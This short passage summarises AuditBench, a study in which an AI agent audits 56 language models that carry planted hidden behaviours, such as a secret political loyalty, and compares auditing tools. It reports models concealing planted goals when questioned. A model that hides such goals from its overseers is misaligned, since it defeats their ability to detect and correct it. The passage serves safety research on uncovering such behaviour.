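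*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search for hidden faults on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the investigator. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that the model doesn't disclose when asked. The researchers measured how often the agent identified the behaviour with different sets of tools. Some tools for examining a model's internals helped, but the agent did best with tools for questioning the model from outside. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples.
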